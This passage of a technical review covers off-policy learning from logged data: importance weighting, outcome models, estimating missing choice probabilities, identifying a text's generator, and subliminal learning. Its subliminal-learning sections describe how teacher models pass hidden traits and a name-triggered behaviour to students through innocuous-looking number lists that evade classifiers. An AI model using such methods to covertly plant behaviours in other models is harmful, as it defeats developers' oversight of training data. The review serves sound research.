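# Learning from data produced by an opaque earlier policy

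## Logged data, policies and selection bias

Off-policy learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that uses records of one decision-maker's choices to predict or improve the results of another. A search company does this when it uses last year's clicks, made on pages arranged by last year's ranking system, to estimate how a new ranking system would have performed. Hospitals do it with old patient files, and developers of language models do it when they train a model on an earlier model's replies or on labels from a group of annotators. In all these cases, the data include results only for the choices the earlier system made, and that system made some choices far more often than others, frequently for reasons related to the outcomes.

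The standard correction requires knowing how likely the earlier system was to make each choice. This probability is easy to get if someone still has the system or if it was recorded at the time. Often neither is true, for example, when the company has retired the model, the ranking system was an undocumented patchwork, or the annotators are anonymous.

A *policy* is any rule, model or group of people that picks an action for a given input, possibly at random. The action might be a reply, a ranking or a label. The *old policy*, also called the behaviour policy or logging policy, is the one that produced the data. The *target policy* is the one someone wants to train or whose results they want to predict. The *log* records, for each case, the input $x$, the action $a$ that the old policy took, and the result $r$. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues,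 2015) studies this setting, usually called the contextual bandit. In its advertising example, a website's log shows whether a user clicked on the ad that was displayed, but not whether the user would have clicked on the ads that were left out.

The *choice probability*, written $\mu(a \mid x)$, is the probability that the old policy takes action $a$ on input $x$. Most authors call it the propensity, but usage is loose. For example, the lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) use "propensity score" for both this probability and a ratio built from it.

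### A help desk with two kinds of question

Suppose a company's old help-desk model answered 1,000 customer questions, 500 easy and 500 hard, and gave each one either a short or a long reply. The model picked the length at random, with a 0.8 probability of a short reply for easy questions and 0.2 for hard ones. The company recorded whether each reply solved the customer's problem.

| Question | Reply | Choice probability | Replies | Successes | Success rate |
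|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Short | 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Easy | Long | 0.2 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Hard | Short | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Hard | Long | 0.8 | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Short replies succeeded 350 times out of 500 (70%), and long replies 250 times out of 500 (50%). Yet long replies succeeded ten percentage points more often than short ones on both easy and hard questions. The raw totals are misleading because four fifths of the short replies went to easy questions. They mix the effect of reply length with the old policy's way of choosing it, which is selection bias. When the bias is strong enough to reverse a comparison, as it is here, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox.

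In real data, too, a comparison can reverse once the cases are split into groups. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of kidney-stone treatments in which open surgery cured 78% of patients and a less invasive puncture cured 83%, although surgery had the higher cure rate for both small and large stones. The puncture did better overall because doctors had used it for most of the small stones, which were less serious. The paper also describes a reversal in the advertising logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Users clicked the second ad on a page more often when the system rated the top ad as likely to attract clicks (7.5% against 6.2%), but the order reversed when the pages were split by the system's rating of the second ad. Bottou and colleagues did not fully trust the reversed result either, because another factor that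 nobody had thought of could reverse it again.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes selection bias in language-model logs. Facts about a user can influence both which model they use and how they judge its output, so differences in logged scores between models may partly reflect differences between their groups of users.

### Importance weighting

The usual repair is to count each record more or less heavily, according to how over- or under-represented it is. The *importance weight* of a record is the target policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's probability of it. Writing $\pi$ for the target policy, the estimate of its average result from $n$ records is

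$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i .$$

The target policy "always short" gives long replies probability 0, so those records drop out. An easy question with a short reply gets weight 1/0.8 = 1.25. A hard question with a short reply gets 1/0.2 = 5, because the old model gave short replies to only one hard question in five, while the target policy would give them to all. The estimate is (320 × 1.25 + 30 × 5)/1,000 = 550/1,000, or 55%. For "always long" it is (90 × 5 + 160 × 1.25)/1,000 = 650/1,000, or 65%. The old model's own success rate was 60%, so a company that trusted the raw totals and switched to short replies would have lowered its success rate by five points, when switching to long replies would have raised it by five.

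The proof that this works in general takes one line. For a fixed input, the old policy takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a \mid x)$, and the record then contributes the result times $\pi(a \mid x)/\mu(a \mid x)$. Writing $v(x,a)$ for the expected result of action $a$ on input $x$, the average contribution is

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,v(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,v(x,a),$$

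which is the target policy's expected result. The old policy's preferences cancel. Nothing in the argument requires a theory of why some replies succeed, which is the method's great attraction. But the cancelling works only if $\mu(a \mid x)$ is above zero wherever $\pi(a \mid x)$ is. This condition is *overlap*: the old policy sometimes takes every action the target policy would take, on every kind of input where the target policy would take it. Other names for it are coverage, support and positivity.

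Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Agarwal and Kakade derive the estimate's variance and show that it grows roughly with the square of the weights. For the help desk, their formula gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points for "always long", compared with about 1.5 for a live trial of that policy on 1,000 questions. Most of the excess comes from the 100 easy questions with long replies, each of which counts as five. Weights in practice can be far larger than 5. Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, examined 21 million records from the advertising company Criteo and found one with a weight of about 49,000. That record made the error margin on one estimate about nine times as wide as on another portion of the same data.

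The method works well when the weights are moderate and the probabilities are known. Bottou and colleagues randomly scaled the score threshold an ad had to meet to appear in Bing's most prominent position, and recorded each scaling factor. They used data from 22 million result pages to predict the number of ads shown, clicks and revenue under other thresholds. When they lowered the thresholds by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic, the results closely matched the predictions. This is good evidence for the formula, but the case was especially favourable because the experimenters had designed the randomness themselves.

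### Outcome models

A second route leaves the choice probabilities alone and predicts results directly. An *outcome model*, $\hat r(x,a)$, is a prediction of the result from the input and the action, which the analyst fits to the log. The analyst then asks what it predicts for the target policy's actions, and averages over all the inputs in the log:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

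The simplest outcome model for the help desk is the last column of the table. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, so "always short" scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, and "always long" scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%.

These are the same figures as before. The two methods are equivalent when the true averages and true probabilities go into both, as Hernán and Robins prove in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), where they call the averaging step by its epidemiological name, standardisation. In the help-desk example, weighting turns the 320 successes on easy questions into 320 × 1.25 = 400. The outcome model applies the success rate of 320/400 to all 500 easy questions, which also gives 400.

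The two differ on real inputs because customers' questions do not fall into two tidy kinds. The outcome model has to generalise from similar cases, and it can do so badly. A model that used only reply length would return the raw figures of 70% and 50%, with all their bias. Agarwal and Kakade note that such bias may not shrink however much data is collected. Dudík and colleagues add that analysts typically fit the model without reference to the target policy, so it may be accurate for actions that policy would rarely take and poor for those it would take often. But an outcome model involves no division by small probabilities, and its estimates usually vary much less from sample to sample.

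### Evaluating a policy and training one

Everything so far has concerned *evaluation*, which means predicting the average result of a target policy fixed in advance. *Training* means searching for a policy whose average result is high. Both use the same log and often the same formulas, but they are prone to different errors.

On the help desk, we can train a policy by evaluating every candidate and keeping the best. With two kinds of question and two lengths, there are four policies that always treat the same kind of question the same way. "Always short" scores 55%, "always long" scores 65%, and the two mixed policies score 60% each, so we pick "always long". With twenty kinds of question, there would be more than a million such policies. Evaluating them all would be possible in principle, as Agarwal and Kakade observe, but very inefficient.

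The statistical problem is worse than the computational one. A search over many policies tends to find those whose estimates are too high. Graduate Descent's blog tutorial *Counterfactual reasoning and learning from logged data* explains how this happens with importance weighting. Records of actions the old policy rarely took get large weights, so a few lucky records can make a policy look excellent, and the search favours the actions the log covers least. Outcome models have a similar fault. In *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) imagine a log with a million examples of one action and a hundred of another. A model fitted to this log will give up accuracy on the rare action to gain it on the common one. The new policy then picks whichever action has the higher prediction, so it may pick the rare one wherever the model overrates it.

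Training a policy can be easier than evaluating it, however. Ma and colleagues show that a developer without any choice probabilities can still adjust a policy to raise a lower bound on its improvement over the old one. But the developer cannot calculate the bound, so they cannot tell whether it is above zero.

Whatever the old policy was, both jobs estimate what would have happened while the log was being recorded. Those estimates apply to the future only if the inputs, and people's reactions to the actions, stay much the same.

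### Where the correction fails

The 55% and 65% came out right because the log held everything the formulas needed. There are three ways it can fall short.

**If nobody stored the choice probabilities**, the importance weight has no denominator. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* lists this as a common obstacle in industry, even for systems that did choose at random. *Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) uses "learning from logged data" when the old policy is known and "learning from observational data" when it is not. An analyst can try to estimate the missing probabilities. On the help desk, 400 short replies to 500 easy questions give an estimate of 0.8. Estimation is harder for a language model, whose input may include raw text, conversation history, retrieved documents and details of the user, as *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points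 out. Errors in the estimated policy can carry through to the final figure and invalidate its confidence interval.

**The old policy never tried some actions.** Suppose the old model had always given hard questions a long reply. The log would then contain no short replies to hard questions, and overlap would fail for "always short". The weighting formula would still return 40%, because it would in effect count every missing reply as a failure. An outcome model would extrapolate instead. If it assumed that length matters equally for easy and hard questions, it would predict 30% for short replies to hard questions. That would be right, but only because the example happens to have a ten-point gap in both rows. The log could not confirm the assumption, even with more data from the same policy. Without such an assumption, the log can only place "always short" between 40% and 90%.

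**The old policy used information that is not in the log.** *Hidden information*, or a hidden confounder, is anything unrecorded that influenced both the old policy's choice and the result. Wang gives the example of human operators who overrule the system. If we delete the "easy" and "hard" labels from the help-desk log, an outcome model can use only reply length, and it returns biased estimates of 70% and 50%. Estimating the choice probabilities gives the same answers, because short and long replies each make up half the log and so every weight becomes 2.

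Stored probabilities would still correct the estimate. If each record included the probability, 0.8 or 0.2, with which the old model made its choice, weighting would give 55% and 65% without anyone knowing which questions were hard. Ma and colleagues demonstrate this on the kidney-stone data. They hid the size of the stones and treated the frequencies of the doctors' choices as if they were probabilities stored by a randomising system. Weighting put the cure rate of surgery at 83.3%, plus or minus 5.0, which is the correct figure for the whole group of patients. The outcome model's estimate of 78.0%, plus or minus 1.6, had a narrower margin but was wrong.

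Stored probabilities can also reveal that the old policy used information missing from the log. If two help-desk records are identical in the log except for stored probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, something outside the log must have caused the difference. Ma and colleagues found signs of this in the Criteo data, where no policy they fitted to the published features could reproduce the old system's choices. However, a poorly chosen model can also cause this failure.

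Without stored probabilities, this check is impossible. If the inputs fall into a manageable number of kinds, an analyst can still find untried actions by searching the log for combinations of input and action that never occur. That search can't detect information that the earlier policy used but the log omits. *Causal Inference* explains that testing for such information would require comparing the results of people who received an action with the results everyone else would have had under the same action, which can't be observed.

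## Finding out what can be known about the source

If nobody stored the choice probabilities, some may still be recoverable from the old model, which may remain on a company's server or be available through a supplier's interface. The work therefore starts with an inventory of what remains of the old policy. It can be in one of four states, which permit different corrections.

| What remains | What an analyst can learn | Corrections this permits |
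|---|---|---|
| The old model, which can score text | The probability of any logged reply, if the original settings also survive | Importance weighting with computed probabilities; outcome models |
| The old model, but only as a source of new samples | How often it takes each broad type of action on a given input | Weighting with estimated probabilities; outcome models |
| Only the log of inputs, actions and results | How often the old policy took each action on similar inputs | The same two, if the log holds everything that influenced both choices and results |
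| Only actions and results, without inputs | Overall frequencies, and clues in the content | None that adjusts for the type of input |

Scoring means giving a language model an input and a finished reply and reading off the probability of each successive *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole reply is the product

$$\mu(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

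This supplies the denominator of the importance weight directly, even years later.

If a model only returns samples, the analyst can send it a logged question many times and count how often each kind of reply comes up. A thousand replies to one hard help-desk question would estimate the 0.2 probability of a short reply to within about 2.5 percentage points. Counting also tests overlap, because if no short reply turns up in a thousand tries, its probability is very likely below 0.3%. But counting can't give the probability of an exact text, since a 40-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 comes up only about once in 750 million tries. The analyst can use coarser actions instead, such as reply length, but then the weights correct only for length and not for other differences between the old model's short replies and the new one's.

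If the old model is no longer available, the inputs are the most important thing to have. An analyst can use them to estimate the old policy from the choices it made, as in the help desk example, where 400 of 500 easy questions got short replies. Without the inputs, the analyst usually can't compute the numerator of the importance weight either, because the target policy's probability also depends on the question.

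### Why surviving weights may not be enough

A model's weights (its learned parameters) determine its choice probabilities only together with the settings in use at the time. One such setting is the temperature $T$, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the model picks a token:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}} .$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they have 0.94 and 0.06, so a record with the rarer token should count 17 times instead of 5. Errors from assuming the wrong temperature multiply over the tokens of a long reply.

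Many systems also truncate the distribution before sampling. "Top-p" sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.8, the rarer token in the example would never appear. The weights would still give it a probability of 0.2, so the analyst would wrongly assume overlap.

A missing system prompt, the standing instruction a developer puts before the user's text, can do as much damage. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write number sequences under a prompt that told it to love a particular animal, then scored the sequences with the same weights. The average loss (negative log-probability, so lower means a better fit) was 0.410 under the true prompt and 0.516 under the model's default prompt. If these are per-token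 averages, as is usual, scoring under the default prompt understates the probability of a typical 40-token sequence by a factor of about 70.

But the prompt may be recoverable. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the model, the true prompt has a lower expected loss than any other on unfiltered samples drawn at temperature 1. Their method, SALVE, tunes a string of artificial token vectors until the frozen model fits the data, has the model describe those vectors in words, and builds a prompt from the sentences that fit best. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The average loss fell to 0.437, which closes three quarters of the gap, though by the same calculation a 40-token sequence would still be off by a factor of about three. An analyst could use the same principle to choose between candidate temperatures or model versions, since the true settings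 have the lowest expected loss on unfiltered output.

Many logs pool replies from several versions of a model. If hard questions were split evenly at random between a version that gave short replies with probability 0.2 and one that did so with probability 0.6, the overall probability of a short reply to a hard question was 0.4. An analyst who had only the first version, and no record of which version answered each question, would give those short replies a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 instead of the correct 1/0.4 = 2.5.

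Later filtering is harder to undo. If a filter keeps reply $a$ to input $x$ with probability $k(x,a)$, the surviving data follow

$$\mu_{\text{kept}}(a \mid x) = \frac{\mu(a \mid x)\,k(x,a)}{\sum_b \mu(b \mid x)\,k(x,b)} .$$

The sum runs over every reply the model might have given, so the analyst needs to know the filter's rule for discarded replies as well as kept ones. A filter that kept only successful replies would be worse, because every action left in the log would have a success rate of 100% and no weighting could recover the failures.

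Besides the model file, an inventory of the source should include the sampling settings, the prompts, the filtering code and the dates on which versions changed, because these may be just as useful.

### Identifying the generator from its text

If nobody knows which model wrote the data, it may be possible to tell from the text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained classifiers to identify which of seven language models had written a report on financial risk, a task where guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Armstrong then had another model rewrite the reports and ran the classifiers again.

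| Version of the text | Word-based classifier correct | Transformer classifier correct | Wrong source named alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Translated and translated back | 96.7% | 78.7% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% | 0.3% |
| Rewritten to evade detection | 46.9% | 48.9% | 0.3% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% | 40.8% |

The last column comes from a detector that could abstain. It returned a set of possible sources designed to include the right one 95% of the time. Armstrong counted it as answering only when the set held a single name. On paraphrased text it nearly always abstained, as a user would want. On style-rewritten text it gave a single wrong name for 40.8% of passages, and for 85.7% of those from the worst-affected model. A user who trusted that name would then compute choice probabilities from the wrong model.

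Training on examples of the rewriting methods helped a great deal. A classifier based on letter sequences then scored at least 99.3% on each method. When Armstrong left only style rewriting out of its training, it scored 83.4% on that method. But the user has to know roughly what happened to the text. Generators absent from the training data were another difficulty. When Armstrong withheld one of the seven models from training, the score for recognising it as unknown ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

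Telling generated text from human text was much easier, and detection stayed nearly perfect after every kind of rewriting. But the human texts were paragraphs from company filings and the generated ones were summaries, so the detector may have relied on the difference in task.

Armstrong also tested whether knowing the source helps in choosing training data. In each of three rounds, a small model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) wrote 160 passages, a selection rule kept 80, and the model trained on those. One rule kept the passages that the source classifier attributed least confidently to a single known generator. Another kept those with the lowest *perplexity*, meaning the ones a fixed reference model predicted best. Armstrong then measured how well each resulting model predicted 200 human-written paragraphs.

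Performance declined steadily under both rules. Perplexity on the human text rose by an average of 7.54 points per round under the perplexity rule and 7.37 under the source rule. The difference of 0.176 had a 95% interval from −0.794 to +1.267. The perplexity rule did better in all five paired runs after the first round, but its lead did not last. The two rules did choose different passages, with only about 36 of 80 in common, fewer than two random draws would share on average.

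This is weak evidence that the rules are equally good. With five runs per rule, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 1.48 points per round, but only a 16% chance of detecting a gap of half a point. Random selection scored 7.39 points, about the same as either rule. The experiment was also an odd test of provenance, because every candidate came from the same model, which the source classifier had never seen. So the source rule could not separate passages by origin, and in effect ranked them by how atypical they looked.

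*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a screening score for analysts who have only a collection of text of unknown origin, with no inputs and no candidate generators. The score measures how far the collection is from a reference sample of text that predates widespread AI writing, based on the variety of its vocabulary, its share of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each document. It ranked collections by their degree of contamination with AI-written text, and did so nearly as well when the test text came from model families absent from its development. The experiments were small, and contamination did not reduce accuracy in a fine-tuning check, so they could not show whether removing flagged text would help. The score also does not identify which model wrote the text.

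A model trained on the missing data can sometimes reveal part of it. Developers often *distil* a large reasoning model by training a smaller one on its worked solutions, and keep the dataset private. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, gave the smaller model questions and measured how certain it was of each of the first 300 tokens of its answer. It was nearly certain more often on questions from its training set. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the test scored 0.918 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, and caught 47% of the training questions at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test can confirm that a suspected question was in the training set, but it does not recover the large model's answer. Zhang and colleagues consider that generally infeasible, because generation is random and developers filter the results.

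### Subliminal learning

Generated data can also pass on a preference that no reader would notice in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, for example. They have the teacher continue lists of numbers and filter out every reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the owl prompt. When they ask the student to name its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's.

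A control student gets the same training on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt. This control is essential because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on such neutral data can also shift a model's stated preferences.

The effect can be very large. In the reproduction with Qwen2.5-7B, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 78% for the student of a Trump-prompted teacher. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. Some animals, including elephants, became less popular after students trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred them. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate the lists of a teacher that preferred pandas from neutral ones, but it scored 0.53, barely better than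 guessing.

In the original experiments, the trait passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Cloud and colleagues explained this by suggesting that a teacher and student with the same starting weights respond to training in related ways. Under suitable conditions, a training step that brings the student closer to the teacher's outputs on any input also moves its weights toward the teacher's, which changes its behaviour on other inputs.

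A shared base model makes transfer much stronger, but it is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small research models that differ in known ways. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students were more likely to choose the target animal than any control was, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% were, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models of different sizes and architectures.

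Traits more complicated than a harmless preference for an animal can pass the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

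The old policy need not have written any of the text. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start from an existing dataset in which each prompt $p$ has a preferred reply $r^+$ and a rejected reply $r^-$. They score each pair by how much a system prompt $s$ increases a model's leaning towards the preferred reply:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)} .$$

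Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the trait that $s$ describes. Hu and colleagues found that such effects carry over to different student models. An old system that only ranked or filtered other people's writing could therefore leave its preferences in the data too.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments train the student by *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small addition,

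$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA ,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can take. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights freely.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on the use of LoRA. In its experiments with Qwen, transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), fell at high ranks, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student trained under Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The paper concludes that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

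Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to the experimental settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for all ranks, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak vanished and the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time under full fine-tuning. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. At the higher ranks, forty passes over 10,000 lists did not have the same effect as training on more distinct lists. Their explanation is that the trait is a simple change that fits all the lists at once, and that a student tends to learn it when it is too constrained,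 or has too many examples, to memorise the lists.

Feng and colleagues report each setting at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their figures show how much transfer training can produce, not how much it usually produces. Still, other groups have found the effect without LoRA. Tang and colleagues observed it when they fully fine-tuned a small Pythia model with the simplest standard training algorithm. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated cats more often than the original model did.

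The claim that LoRA causes the effect is therefore wrong, although LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce from a small dataset. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same default prompt as in training, so their results do not affect the finding about system prompts. A developer who changes the prompt between training and use may see much less of the trait, or may merely fail to notice it during testing.

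### What inspecting the content can replace

Inspecting the text can sometimes make up for a missing source label. If the text is close to its original form and its generator is among the known candidates, a classifier can identify the generator, and an analyst who can still load that model can use it to score the replies. Inspection can also detect heavy contamination in a collection that has no records.

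Reading the records is a poor substitute for knowing the old policy's preferences, which may exist only as slight shifts in probability across thousands of records. These shifts seem to be simpler in some models than in others. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Removing a visible pattern may not stop the transfer either. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) found that students still differed according to their teacher after the experimenters had fixed the number values that seemed to carry the trait.

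A more direct check is to train a trial student and a control student and compare them, but this can miss things as well. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured 30 possible answers for each teacher and found that some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. For example, a teacher prompted to prefer emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. A trial can also wrongly suggest that the data carries no trait. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from datasets that had produced no visible effect in a student under the standard training method.

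If the teacher's weights and prompt are both available, importance weighting can correct for the prompt's influence without knowledge of the trait. Each list is weighted by its probability without the prompt divided by its probability with the prompt. This cancels the prompt's influence in expectation, but the ratios for whole sequences could vary so widely that a few lists dominate the training. A classifier or reader can't determine the two probabilities from the text alone, so if the teacher is no longer available, an analyst has to estimate them from the choices in the log.

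## Estimating the missing choice probabilities

Estimating the old policy is a prediction problem: given a logged input, how likely was each action? The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate policy that makes the logged actions most probable:

$$\hat\mu = \arg\max_{\mu_\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_\theta(a_i \mid x_i).$$

For the help desk, the estimated probabilities are the observed frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2. With thousands of questions, the analyst needs a model that generalises between similar ones, such as a logistic regression or a neural network. Before using the model's probabilities for weighting, the analyst should check that they are accurate and inspect the resulting weights.

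### Checking the fitted policy

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies. Among all the records where it gives a short reply a probability of 0.8, about 80% should have short replies. Importance weighting divides by the probability itself, so an overconfident model makes the weights wrong even when its top guesses are good. Developers often judge a classifier by how often its top guess is right, which doesn't measure calibration.

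Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, argue that weighted estimates are unbiased only if the probabilities are calibrated. Isotonic regression, one of the methods in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025), is a common way to calibrate them. It replaces each predicted probability with the frequency of the action among records with similar predictions, without reversing the order of any two predictions. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) fits such adjustments on records that the original model was not trained on.

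However, the estimated probabilities have to be right for each kind of input, not just calibrated overall. If the help-desk log lacks the "easy" and "hard" labels, a model that gives every reply a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but still leads to the biased raw figures.

In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) ran a stricter check on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. The old policy was the doctors' choice among 25 combinations of drug doses. For each of 500 test cases, they compared a model's predicted distribution with the treatments that similar patients received. Their measure, total variation distance, is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. A neural network's distance averaged 0.21 for the mildest cases and 0.43 for the most severe, which were rarer. A nearest-neighbours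 model, which counts what doctors did for the most similar patients in its training data, averaged 0.13 and 0.20.

This comparison favours nearest neighbours because the benchmark is also a count over similar patients. But nearest neighbours also did better on a test with a known answer. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the average result of the other group's treatment, which they could also observe directly. When they weighted the records using the neural network's probabilities, the mean squared error was 4.04 for a random division and 4.65 when one group contained only patients who had never received vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). With nearest neighbours, the errors were 2.48 and 2.04.

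Once the probabilities look reasonable, the analyst can compute the weights. They should average about 1, because the expected weight on any input is $\sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x)/\mu(a \mid x) = 1$. If a few are very large, the estimate depends on a few records. The *effective sample size* measures how badly:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single record has nearly all the weight. For "always long" on the help desk, 100 records have weight 5, 400 have weight 1.25 and the rest have weight 0, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/3,125 = 320. For a million records of weight 1 plus one of weight 49,000, like the extreme record in the Criteo data, it would be about 460.

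Although a low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. The model that gives every reply a probability of 0.5 has an effective sample size of 500 for "always long", which is higher than 320, but it gives the wrong answer.

### Why estimated probabilities can beat the true ones

Estimated probabilities can give more accurate results than the true ones. Suppose an old policy flipped a fair coin 100 times to choose between actions A and B. It chose A 60 times, and A succeeded every time. The target policy is "always A". With the true probability of 0.5, each A record gets a weight of 2, and the estimated success rate is 60 × 2/100 = 1.2, which is impossible. The estimated probability is 60/100 = 0.6, so each A record gets a weight of 1/0.6, and the estimated success rate is 60 × (1/0.6)/100 = 1.0, which is correct.

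The estimated weights correct for how the coin actually landed in this log, whereas the true weights correct only for its average behavior. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019) proves that the advantage is general in large samples if the set of policies the analyst searches includes the true old policy. The estimate then converges to the target policy's true value as the log grows, and its asymptotic variance is no higher than with the true probabilities. In small logs the estimate is biased, and the theorem gives no guarantee about its variance.

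For the help desk, using the frequencies in each log instead of the true probabilities would cut the standard error for "always long" from about 4.6 percentage points to about 2.1.

Estimating the choice probabilities separately for different values of an input can help even if the old policy ignored that input. Suppose the old model chose between short and long replies by flipping a fair coin, whatever the question. By chance, more than half of the hard questions might still have received long replies, and estimating the probability separately for easy and hard questions would correct for this. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) prove in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* that in large samples the extra detail never makes such an estimate less precise, and that it helps whenever the result depends on the input. An analyst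 should therefore include inputs that predict the result, even without evidence that the old policy used them, although doing so increases bias in small samples.

To get this benefit, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the same records used in the final estimate. Hanna and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world. Probabilities estimated from a separate dataset did much worse than the true ones in small samples and only matched them in large ones. Probabilities estimated from the original log and the separate data combined also did worse in small samples. Only those estimated from the original log alone beat the true probabilities at every sample size.

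But using the same records twice can cause overfitting. Suppose every help-desk question has a unique wording, and a large neural network memorises which reply each one got. It then gives every logged reply a probability of 1. All the long replies get a weight of 1, and the estimate for "always long" is 250/1,000, or 25%, when the true figure is 65%. Hanna and colleagues saw a milder version of this when training networks on simulated robots. Early in training, the networks gave the logged actions low probabilities and the estimates were too high. Later the estimates became too low.

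The standard safeguard is to stop training when the network's predictions on held-out records are at their best. In these tests, the result was usually at least as accurate as with the true probabilities, but this method did not pick the best model. On one robot, a smaller network with worse held-out predictions had about 25% less squared error. Hanna and colleagues found no better stopping rule.

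### The doubly robust estimator

An analyst who has both a fitted old policy and an outcome model does not have to choose between them. The outcome model's mistakes appear in the log as residuals, $r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)$, the differences between actual and predicted results. The residuals are for the old policy's actions, so the analyst weights them to estimate the average mistake under the target policy. Adding this to the outcome model's estimate gives the *doubly robust estimator*:

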